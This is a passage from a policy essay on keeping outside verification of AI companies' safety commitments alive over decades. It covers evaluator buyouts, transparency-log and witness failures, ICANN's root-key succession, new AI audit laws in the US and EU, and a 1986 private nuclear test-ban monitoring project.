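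A Chinese summary of that report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that a senior OpenAI executive suggested a price over four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire had announced in February. Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run, a business calculation that a higher offer might have changed. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, already owned a small part of the firm, having invested $1 million in 2025.

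A small evaluator could lose its ability to do a certain kind of audit if a developer hired one key researcher, even without buying the whole organisation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire.

Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* reports that OpenAI has also discussed buying Trail of Bits, a security firm whose audits are well known among cryptocurrency projects. wallstreet-online's *OpenAI schlägt zurück* describes the talks as early and says they may end without a deal. If OpenAI bought Trail of Bits, the firm could no longer serve as its outside auditor, and OpenAI's rivals would probably hesitate to show the firm their systems. The firm's earlier reports would remain as reliable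 as when it wrote them.

An evaluator's contract could require it to disclose serious takeover talks and, if the audited company buys it, to pass its working papers to an agreed successor. Nonprofits such as METR have no shares to sell, which protects them from an ordinary takeover, but they can still lose their staff.

### Technical failure

Certificate Transparency logs have existed long enough to show how logs fail. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer, who runs a service that monitors these logs, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log had to close. When a log accepts a certificate, it issues a signed receipt and must add the certificate to its tree within a fixed time. Several of the failures concern this requirement.

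| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log issued a receipt but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after its deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was offline for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed checkpoints that contradicted each other | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| The log gave out an inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody compromised the log's private key | 1 | 1 |

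Only one of the 23 failures came from a security breach. Most happened because logs accepted certificates faster than they could process them, or because their databases were unsuitable or hard to repair. Ayer attributes two to cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory. In 2016 an operator used a real log's key for a test log, and in 2020 another connected a test log to a real log's storage. Both mistakes produced contradictory checkpoints.

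In an abstract on Transparency.dev, a website about transparency logs, Ayer writes that the checks on logs were meant to catch malicious operators but in practice have caught honest ones making mistakes. A log that signs contradictory checkpoints can't recover and has to retire, because readers can't tell an accident from a deliberate split view. A log of commitments would be less exposed to most of these mistakes, though a careless operator could still reuse a key. It might receive only a few records a month, so it could wait until each one was in a signed checkpoint before issuing a receipt, as Ayer recommends.

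Other logs close in an orderly way. In August 2025, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free website certificates, announced that it would close its older logs. According to Aas (2025), *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, they would stop accepting records on 30 November and shut down on 28 February 2026. Let's Encrypt had revised these dates so that browsers would fully trust its newer logs before the old ones stopped. Its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists the old logs as formerly operated.

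Feisty Duck, a security publisher, notes that when a certificate log shuts down, issuers move to the remaining ones. At the time, five organisations ran the logs that held most of the world's certificates. Old certificate logs are also rarely needed. Let's Encrypt divides its logs by the certificates' expiry dates, and few people need to check a certificate once it has expired. The Accord, by contrast, has no expiry date, and a reader may want to see it decades later.

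IPng Networks, a small operator, keeps its closed logs available. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes copying each log into an archive at least two weeks after the last date the log covers, then waiting at least two more weeks before removing the original address. The archive includes a log that IPng retired because of a software bug. IPng also sends its logs to a separate archive that Geomys maintains, so the records do not depend on IPng's survival.

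### Loss of interest

In August 2011 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike proposed Convergence, a scheme to replace the companies that vouch for websites' identities. A browser would check a site's certificate with several independent servers, called notaries. Users would choose their notaries and decide whether a certificate needed approval from one, a majority or all of them. They could drop a notary they no longer trusted without losing access to the sites it had verified.

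Marlinspike released Convergence as a Firefox add-on in August 2011, and the security company Qualys announced in September that it would run two notaries. Marlinspike released the last version in January 2012. He said that a Chrome version was impossible, and turned to a more modest proposal. Other developers continued a variant until about 2014, and by June 2016 both of Qualys's notaries appeared to be offline.

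Convergence could have survived the loss of any single notary, but all of its notaries depended on people continuing to use it. They probably had little reason to run servers that almost nobody contacted. Witnesses that served only AI commitments might also stop running once public attention moved on. General-purpose witnesses already sign for logs of software and firmware, so they would have a reason to keep running even if nobody checked a safety policy for years.

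### Who runs the witnesses now

Operators of public witnesses promise little about continuity. Google's TrustFabric team, which also maintains Google's certificate logs, says on Transparency.dev that its development witnesses "should not be relied upon for any reason". Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness "has decent odds of encountering bugs". IPng Networks, which runs its witnesses as a courtesy to other developers, is the only one of the three to give an end date.

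| Operator | Witnesses on offer | Promise of continuity | Shared dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TrustFabric team | Development and staging (a last rehearsal before full service). Production witness in preparation | Development witnesses may disappear or change keys without notice. Staging witnesses keep their data and keys unless there is a good reason | Google Cloud |
| Geomys | One staging witness | Plans to run it "for the foreseeable future" | The same machine as its production certificate logs |
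| IPng Networks | One testing and one staging witness. Production witness has no launch date | Support until 21 December 2029, with new keys every year | Witness software from Google's team |

IPng says it supports each witness for at least three years ahead and updates the commitment annually. This is much more useful to a log's operator than a promise of support for "the foreseeable future", because it fixes a date by which a replacement must be ready. But three years is short compared with the life of the Accord. All three operators also run their witnesses on a best-effort basis or without staff on call, though Google's team invites anyone who wants a guaranteed level of service to discuss it.

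The operators also share software and a registry. Let's Encrypt sponsored the development of Sunlight, the software behind Geomys's witness, and IPng uses Sunlight for some of its certificate logs. A flaw in the witness software from Google's team could affect Google's and IPng's witnesses on the same day. All three operators take their lists of logs from the Witness Network registry. A log applies once and many witnesses pick it up automatically, but a mistake in a shared list could spread within minutes.

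The number of devices can be misleading too. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers that TrustFabric built and placed with trusted custodians around the world. This makes it harder for anyone to seize or coerce the whole set. But the article calls TrustFabric the single "reputational unit" behind the network, so the devices should count as one witness.

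### How long a group of attestors lasts

A simple model shows how many attestors a long-lived commitment needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each attestor has a 5 per cent chance of closing in any year, independently of the others. The probability that a given attestor survives 20 years is then 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

If each of *n* bodies has a probability *p* of surviving, the probability that exactly *j* remain is C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* bodies from *n*. With 15 bodies over 20 years, the probability is 0.001 that none remain, 0.011 that one remains and 0.042 that two remain, so the probability that at least three remain is about 0.95. On average, five or six survive.

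| Probability that | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular body remains | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| At least 3 of 15 remain | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | 0.95 |
| At least 8 of 15 remain | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| At least 5 of 7 remain | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

A document survives as long as one copy does. If 15 libraries each hold the Accord, the chance that all of them close within 20 years is about one in 800. But a log needs a quorum of witnesses, and one that requires five out of seven would probably lose its quorum within ten years. Lowering the quorum as witnesses close would eventually allow a split view.

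Replacing witnesses as they close makes the log much more likely to keep its quorum. If the log fills every vacancy at the end of each year, it loses its quorum only when at least three of the seven witnesses close in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.004 a year. The log therefore has a 0.93 chance of keeping its quorum throughout the 20 years, compared with 0.06 without replacements.

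The rules for replacing witnesses need to exist before the first one closes. If the log's operator chose every replacement, it could gradually fill the list with allies, so the remaining witnesses should approve each newcomer by the usual quorum. The newcomer should check the log's whole history before signing, since it would otherwise have to accept its first checkpoint on trust. The log could also record every change to the list, with signatures from enough of the previous witnesses. A reader who had only the 2026 list could then follow the changes forward to 2046.

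All these figures depend on closures being independent. If one team runs all 15 witnesses and has a 5 per cent yearly chance of giving up, the chance that at least three remain after 20 years is 0.36, the same as for a single body. If 15 separate organisations each have that 5 per cent risk, the chance is 0.95. Adding a 2 per cent yearly chance of an event that closes all of them, such as the loss of a common funder, lowers it to 0.63, because the chance of avoiding such an event for 20 years is 0.67.

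Replacement rules help little when a common cause ends all the witnesses at once, because nobody is left to approve new ones. The same 2 per cent risk lowers the figure for seven regularly replaced witnesses from 0.93 to 0.62. A long outage at a single cloud provider also stops a log that needs five cosignatures if three of the seven witnesses use that provider.

### Succession at the internet's root

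The internet's naming system has been a test of a succession scheme since 2010. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a website's name into a numerical address, and an extension called DNSSEC lets computers check signatures on the answers. Every check leads back to a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, guards the private half of this key as part of its duties under the IANA functions.

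IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that ICANN usually uses the root key four times a year, each time to sign the working keys for one three-month period. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the outsiders who attend, describes these ceremonies. The root key stays inside tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect interference. ICANN's staff follow a script while the outsiders compare serial numbers, inspect seals and countersign what they have seen. ICANN streams the whole ceremony live.

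The outsiders also hold physical keys to boxes inside the safes. Nobody has access to everything, and the ceremony cannot begin without a quorum. Each ceremony ends with a review of what went wrong. After a failed safe lock caused a two-day delay, for example, ICANN could change its procedure for the next ceremony.

There are 21 of these community representatives, according to ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (2021). Fourteen attend the ceremonies, seven for each of two sites on opposite sides of the United States, and the other seven hold shares for use in a recovery. Each site has two of the devices, so either site can carry on if the other fails.

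IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has held each of the 21 positions. People directly affiliated with ICANN, with PTI (the ICANN affiliate that performs the IANA functions) or with Verisign (the company that maintains the root zone) cannot serve. Only four of the original 21 representatives remain. That is equivalent to a steady loss of about 10 per cent a year, twice the closure rate assumed above. All seven of the eastern site's original officers have gone, so without successors nobody could hold a ceremony there. Every position is filled, and there are 12 named backups. ICANN replaces officers during ordinary ceremonies, as it did in October 2024 and February 2025.

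ICANN plans for the replacement of the key itself in the same way. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's domain names, sets out the procedure. The dates for the latest change were as follows:

1. ICANN generated the new key.
2. It published the new key next to the old one, starting on 11 January 2025.
3. It began signing with the new key on 11 October 2026.
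4. It will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains how computers learn to trust ICANN's new key without anyone visiting them. The old key has to sign the new one, and the checking software then monitors the new key for at least 30 days before accepting it. An attacker would therefore have to keep control for a month to get a false key accepted. According to ICANN, it had changed the key only once before, in October 2018, after postponing the change for a year. This time it reported that the change had gone as planned, although it was investigating reports that some systems had been affected.

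Outside auditors examine the handling of the root key every year, and IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions. AI commitments could use the same combination of named successors, overlapping keys, rehearsed handovers and annual outside audits, though witnesses would not need safes.

ICANN's arrangement has also survived the end of the US government's formal role. Until 2016, ICANN performed the IANA functions under a contract with NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Critics in Congress called the plan to end the contract a "giveaway" that could help authoritarian regimes, and four states sued, but a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the transition. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and NTIA reports that new accountability rules written by the internet community took effect. On 20 October, NTIA also stopped requiring Verisign to get its permission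 for changes to the root zone.

The ceremonies continued, and ICANN made both key changes without the contract. ICANN (2026) quotes its chair, Tripti Sinha, saying that the arrangement has "endured technological and geopolitical change". She was speaking for the organisation she leads, but the record of ceremonies supports her. That record is weaker evidence that a new body could do the same, because ICANN had years under contract to build its reputation, earns fees from domain names and guards something that almost every internet user needs.

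APNIC's writer worries that both ceremony sites are in the United States. The representatives come from many countries, but a government could stop their work by restricting access to the sites, with or without a contract. The writer suggests considering sites elsewhere, such as near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. Log witnesses don't need a vault, so a log of AI commitments could spread them across several countries from the start.

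## What state backing adds: audit laws, licences and compelled access

ICANN kept its signing ceremonies going after its US government contract ended, but it has never had to get inside a company that wanted to keep it out. AI auditors do. Without a government behind them, they see only what the company agrees to show them. A government can strengthen their position in four ways:

1. It can require companies to undergo audits, so that a company expecting a bad result cannot simply hire nobody.
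2. It can license auditors, so that readers know somebody has checked their competence and independence.
3. It can give auditors a right of access to documents, staff or models.
4. It can penalise companies that lie or refuse access, and auditors who sign false reports.

A law that does only some of this can leave a gap. Licensed auditors may have no clients if companies don't have to hire them, and a compulsory audit proves little if the company can withhold evidence. The table shows what four instruments adopted in 2026 provide.

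| | Duty to be audited | Licence for auditors | Right of access | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed 9 September | No | Optional, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | Auditor can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405, law since 9 September | No | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 | No | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
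| Illinois SB 315, signed 6 July | Every year from 1 January 2028 | No, but some rules on competence and independence | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Up to $1 million for a company's first violation, then $3 million |
| EU Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August | Only when the European Commission decides to evaluate a model | The Commission appoints the experts | Up to model weights and employee-level access | Fines under the EU's AI Act, and temporary bans |

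### California: auditors without a right to audit

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors may call themselves independent verification organizations (IVOs), and when to suspend one. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

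Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary. An early version of the bill gave them a strong incentive to hire one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts hearing injury claims would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. In the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Developers can therefore no longer gain that presumption by hiring a lenient certifier, but they also have less reason to hire a strict one.

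AB 1405 will affect more auditors. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 2029 without registering. An audit is covered if it examines controls a company needs to comply with state law. California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so METR would probably have to register before reviewing whether a company follows its framework. An audit under the White House Accord would be covered only if it examined controls that state law also requires.

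Registration is a weak form of licence. An auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and its audit procedures, and the agency publishes them with a notice that California does not endorse the auditor. The agency doesn't test the auditor's competence before publishing them.

The rules on conduct have more force. Auditors may not examine a system they designed or operated for the company, and nobody may help audit an area they were responsible for at the company within the previous 12 months. The report must describe its limits, including any gaps in the auditor's access, but it goes to the company, which does not have to publish it. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, so a later investigator could check the work.

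### Illinois: a compulsory audit of the company's own rules

The law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Skadden, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each company must publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year.

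Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes to comply with the act. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can forbid notes or copies. The auditor's report states whether the company has "substantially complied", describes material departures, assesses the company's internal controls and names everybody who worked on the audit. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

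This comes close to a full attestation, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars the two from having a financial interest in each other but does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses use Claude, could audit Anthropic.

The penalties are also modest. A company that skipped its first audit would face at most $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost. The Act does not list refusing the auditor access as a separate violation, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit done without the evidence was not the audit the law required. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, which sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

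State officials receive the redacted report, so they cannot easily check whether the company used a trade secrecy claim to hide something embarrassing. The Act protects employees who report dangers to the state or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the outside auditor as a protected recipient. An engineer who reports a danger to the auditor may therefore have no more protection than an OpenAI engineer who reports one to Apollo.

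The greatest limit is that the company writes the framework it is audited against. The auditor checks that the framework covers the required subjects, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights, and that the company follows it. The company can still weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also keep its strongest promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic did after California passed SB 53. The ban on materially false statements would apply to both documents, because it covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, but it does not cover a promise that a company makes sincerely and later abandons.

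### The European Commission's power to look inside

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models and evaluate them, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The detailed rules were a draft until July 2026. Commenting on the draft, Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, supported giving evaluators access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, objected that the draft went well beyond the Act's wording and wanted evaluators to work mainly through an API, the interface that customers' software uses.

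The Commission adopted the rules on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they took effect on 10 August. The final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), keeps the access that CCIA Europe opposed. Evaluators may get the weights, the source code and "all levels of access granted to employees", as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. This access is wider than METR's at Anthropic, which normally excludes the models' architecture.

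The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which keeps the company from seeing the tests and training its next model to pass them. But switching off the logs also removes a precaution against leaks. The regulation allows it only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

The Commission, not the company, selects the experts from applicants, a standing list or its own scientific panel, and considers their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object with reasons but has no veto. An earlier Commission regulation provides that panel members are paid under EU rules. These arrangements resemble the reforms that worked in Gujarat, though without random assignment. The review of past contracts may count against experienced evaluators such as METR and Apollo,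 which have had agreements with several developers.

EU sanctions are far heavier than those in Illinois. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent violation.

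Unlike auditors of voluntary promises, these experts examine whether a model meets the AI Act's requirements or poses serious risks, and they report to the Commission. They must keep companies' secrets, so the public may learn less from them than from METR's published reviews. A company's promise enters the process directly only if the Commission makes it binding. If the company then breaks it, the Commission can reopen a closed case.

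Companies will probably still choose the evaluators for many European audits. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes external evaluations as one way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission has invited specialists to help define the qualifications and independence these evaluators need. It has separate rules for the experts it appoints.

### New York's bill and the FRONTIER Act

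The New York State Senate bill *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, contains all four kinds of support. Large developers would have to hire a verifier every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needed. From 2029 they could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could revoke a verifier's accreditation.

Several details would repair weaknesses in the Illinois law:

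- Refusing access would be a violation in its own right, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million.
- The verifier would check whether the company's redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements contradicted the verifier's findings.
- State officials could inspect the unredacted report.
- The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary.

The third and fourth points matter most to outsiders, because a developer could no longer control both the wording of the summary and who saw the full text. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, even after accreditation began.

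Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee in September. The bill would require an adequacy review as well as the kind of compliance review that Illinois requires. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate, and a second outside body would certify that the company follows it.

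The Department of Commerce would set the criteria for licences and could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty for breaking such an order is $10 million, with up to ten years in prison, according to PRIA's public summary, *HR9925*. The summary puts the revenue threshold for "very large" developers at $5 billion, so a smaller company might never receive an outside judgement on its framework. There is also a gap between the IVO's findings and the government's emergency powers. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill when the sponsors introduced it, but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before catastrophe is imminent (Fathom 2026).

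Germer (2026), an accountant, argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the bill will begin too late unless events are recorded as they happen and verification is truly independent. An auditor with a right to "all materials" gains little if nobody recorded a decision, or if somebody rewrote the record before the audit. A witnessed log would reveal that a record had been rewritten, but not that one was never made.

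Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Policy analyst Justine Gluck, quoted by MLex (2026), expects California's two laws to lead to audit requirements and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

### Who hires the auditor, and who decides what is safe enough?

Almost everyone in this debate now accepts outside verification in principle. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported compulsory third-party reviews. Proposals differ on who controls the auditor and the standard. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares proposals from mid-2026, including the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Fathom has spent two years developing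 one of the competing verification models, so it is a rival to the proposals it criticises.

| | Evaluators | Who sets the safety outcomes | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom | Competing licensed organisations | Government | Wants a real mechanism, but leaves its form open |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Organisations with federal licences | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department | Attorneys general can ask a court |
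| Anthropic | Qualified evaluators, with licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient one | CAISI | Government can block or deter release |
| OpenAI | An auditor the developer hires | CAISI sets only the audit methods | Government advises |

Fathom considers OpenAI's design the weakest because the developer hires its own auditor, which needs no government licence. Licensing would keep out incompetent auditors and those with obvious conflicts of interest, but it would not by itself stop auditors from depending on their clients, which is what corrupted Gujarat's audits. ArcaMax reports that the June draft would require large developers to hire a licensed organisation themselves.

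A larger market can make this worse. Suppose each licensed auditor has a 10 per cent chance of being lenient, independently of the others. A developer that knows the auditors well has a 27 per cent chance of finding a lenient one among three, and 65 per cent among ten. If somebody else assigned the auditor at random, the chance of getting a lenient one would stay at 10 per cent however many there were. Fathom wants competition because it expects rival verifiers to improve their methods, and it would revoke the licences of those whose work doesn't hold up in practice. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years, whereas back-checks would expose it sooner.

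Anthropic's combination of licensing and pooled funding addresses this problem most directly, if Fathom describes it correctly. Fathom itself would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for harm to individuals and property.

The second disagreement is about what standard auditors should apply. An outcome standard might require that a model give no significant help to someone building a biological weapon. A methods standard would specify how to test for this, for example by giving the model the tools a real user would have. OpenAI has emphasised giving the model these tools, because it can do much more with suitable software. Fathom agrees but argues that methods alone never settle what counts as "safe enough". Under a methods standard, a developer could measure a dangerous ability accurately, declare it acceptable and pass the audit.

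The case against having government set the outcomes is that officials may fix them before anyone knows which ones make sense. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, supported the early bill's voluntary approach but warned against settling too soon what the rules should be and who certifies good faith. The objection is stronger against detailed numerical thresholds than against a broad aim such as preventing mass casualties. But a broad aim leaves the difficult judgement to the verifier, so it matters more who hires the verifier.

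### When the government changes its mind

An official testing body can change direction quickly. President Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance. In June 2025, under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the further task of resisting foreign regulation that burdened American companies. CAISI still tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

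The secretary could do this without Congress because no statute defined the institute. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that the June draft would have written CAISI into law, which would make another such change harder. The draft would also have had CAISI license the verifiers and set the safety outcomes. If the institute had licensed auditors since 2024, they would have had to adapt to the new priorities in 2025 or risk losing their licences, even though the companies' promises had not changed.

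Laws also reflect the priorities of the government that writes them. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A compulsory audit might therefore never check a developer's promise to limit military use of its models. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says that the FRONTIER Act will protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the United States the global leader in AI. If these aims conflicted, an auditor whose licence depended on the Commerce Department could come under pressure.

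Foreign readers have additional reasons for doubt. Illinois and California both allow redactions to protect US national security, so a regulator in Brazil or China reading a clean report on an American model could not tell whether the redacted passages concerned a danger to other countries. American companies may have similar worries about European evaluators who can read their source code and switch off the logs. This loss of trust is still largely a prediction, because none of the American licensing schemes is operating yet.

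Capture, in which companies gain influence over the rules meant to control them, is harder to recognise. The X Radio reported in May 2026 that Illinois legislators had amended SB 315 partly to meet concerns from Anthropic, as well as from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of company secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the law by a year and ruled out private lawsuits. Clearer qualifications may well improve the audits, and a change is not bad just because a company supports it.

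California's rules also leave room for company influence. The working groups that advise on standards for IVOs must include engineers from competing AI companies, who have knowledge the state needs and an interest in undemanding tests. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking one during the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after signing a favourable report. But companies do not always get the rules they want. The EU kept the access rules that CCIA Europe opposed, and California dropped the legal shield for certified developers.

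Another level of government can also reverse an audit law. The June federal draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If Congress had passed it that summer, the freeze could have covered the first Illinois audits in 2028. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want uniform national standards rather than differing state rules. Illinois partly prepared for this by letting developers instead follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent audits. A future administration could withdraw guidance much more easily than Congress could repeal a law, though Illinois would then have to update its list of acceptable substitutes.

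A legislature can also weaken a scheme by not funding it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, about as much as METR's whole operating budget. Auditors' fees will go into a special fund, but the agency can spend the money only when the legislature approves it. An auditor accredited in several jurisdictions could keep working if one withdrew its support, but would have to meet each one's rules on independence and secrecy.

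## Can non-state attestors last without a state? The argument premise by premise

Audit laws give outsiders a way into a company, but a later legislature can repeal them or cut off their funding. Attestors without state backing escape that risk and run others. The argument that they can still confirm AI commitments for decades has four premises:

1. An outside body can learn enough without the power to compel anyone.
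2. The company will keep admitting that body when its findings are unwelcome.
3. Someone other than a state will act on a bad finding.
4. The body and its records can withstand pressure, including pressure from governments.

A reader who was 80 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and thought them independent, would be only 41 per cent sure that all four were true (0.8⁴). In practice the premises affect one another. For instance, a company has more reason to tolerate an awkward evaluator if its customers would object to losing that evaluator's reports.

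The first two premises were tested long before AI companies began admitting evaluators. In 1986 a private American group persuaded the Soviet Union to let it put measuring instruments near the country's main nuclear test site.

### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Underground nuclear tests shake the ground, so seismologists can detect them and estimate their size from far away. In 1986 governments disagreed about whether this worked well enough to police a complete ban on testing. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in July 1985. The Reagan administration opposed a ban and claimed that the Soviets had probably broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each test to 150 kilotons.

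On 22 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that they jointly run seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. They signed an agreement six days later. Cochran, the NRDC physicist who conceived the plan, recounts in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) how the group raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence for its equipment in just over a week. The first station opened at Karkaralinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million.

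Only the American side of the project was private. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved the work on the day the first station opened, in its resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). The resolution put the Academy's vice-president, Evgeny Velikhov, in charge of the Soviet team and ordered a newspaper interview and television coverage. The Academy was also a government body, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*.

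The scientists recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial explosions and American nuclear tests in Nevada. They later lowered more sensitive instruments into boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, and NRDC expected these instruments to detect explosions of a few tons on the test site. The Nevada recordings helped to check the American accusation. The rock under Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet test looks bigger on distant instruments than an American test of the same size. Analysts who corrected too little for this had overestimated Soviet tests. A wave loses as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, so recordings of American tests of known size showed how large the correction should be. NRDC's preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised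 Congress, reached the same conclusion from a wider set of studies.

Both governments restricted the scientists' access. NRDC and the Academy had never settled whether the stations could run during Soviet tests, and had signed a memorandum accepting that recording tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, it ordered the stations to shut down around each test. A military official flew to each station a few days before the test to seal the instruments, and an official returned the day after. The American team had trouble getting back to the sites, and by April the stations had been off for about half the time since testing resumed.

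The United States barred Soviet scientists from the Nevada stations unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred way of measuring large tests. The Soviet government refused to let them attend. Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that they were also barred because they did not represent the Soviet government. The scientists were allowed seven days in the country, and chose the station sites in California from slides, rock samples and maps.

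Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) describes the project's best experiment. In early September 1987 the joint team set off three chemical explosions near the Soviet test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20, to imitate the signals of a one-kiloton nuclear test inside a large cavern. Testing in a cavern muffles the shock and is a likely way to cheat. All the stations picked up strong signals, and the team could easily tell one of the blasts from an earthquake that occurred moments before it. Charles Archambeau, the project's chief seismologist, concluded that instruments could detect a muffled one-kiloton test across more than three million square kilometres.

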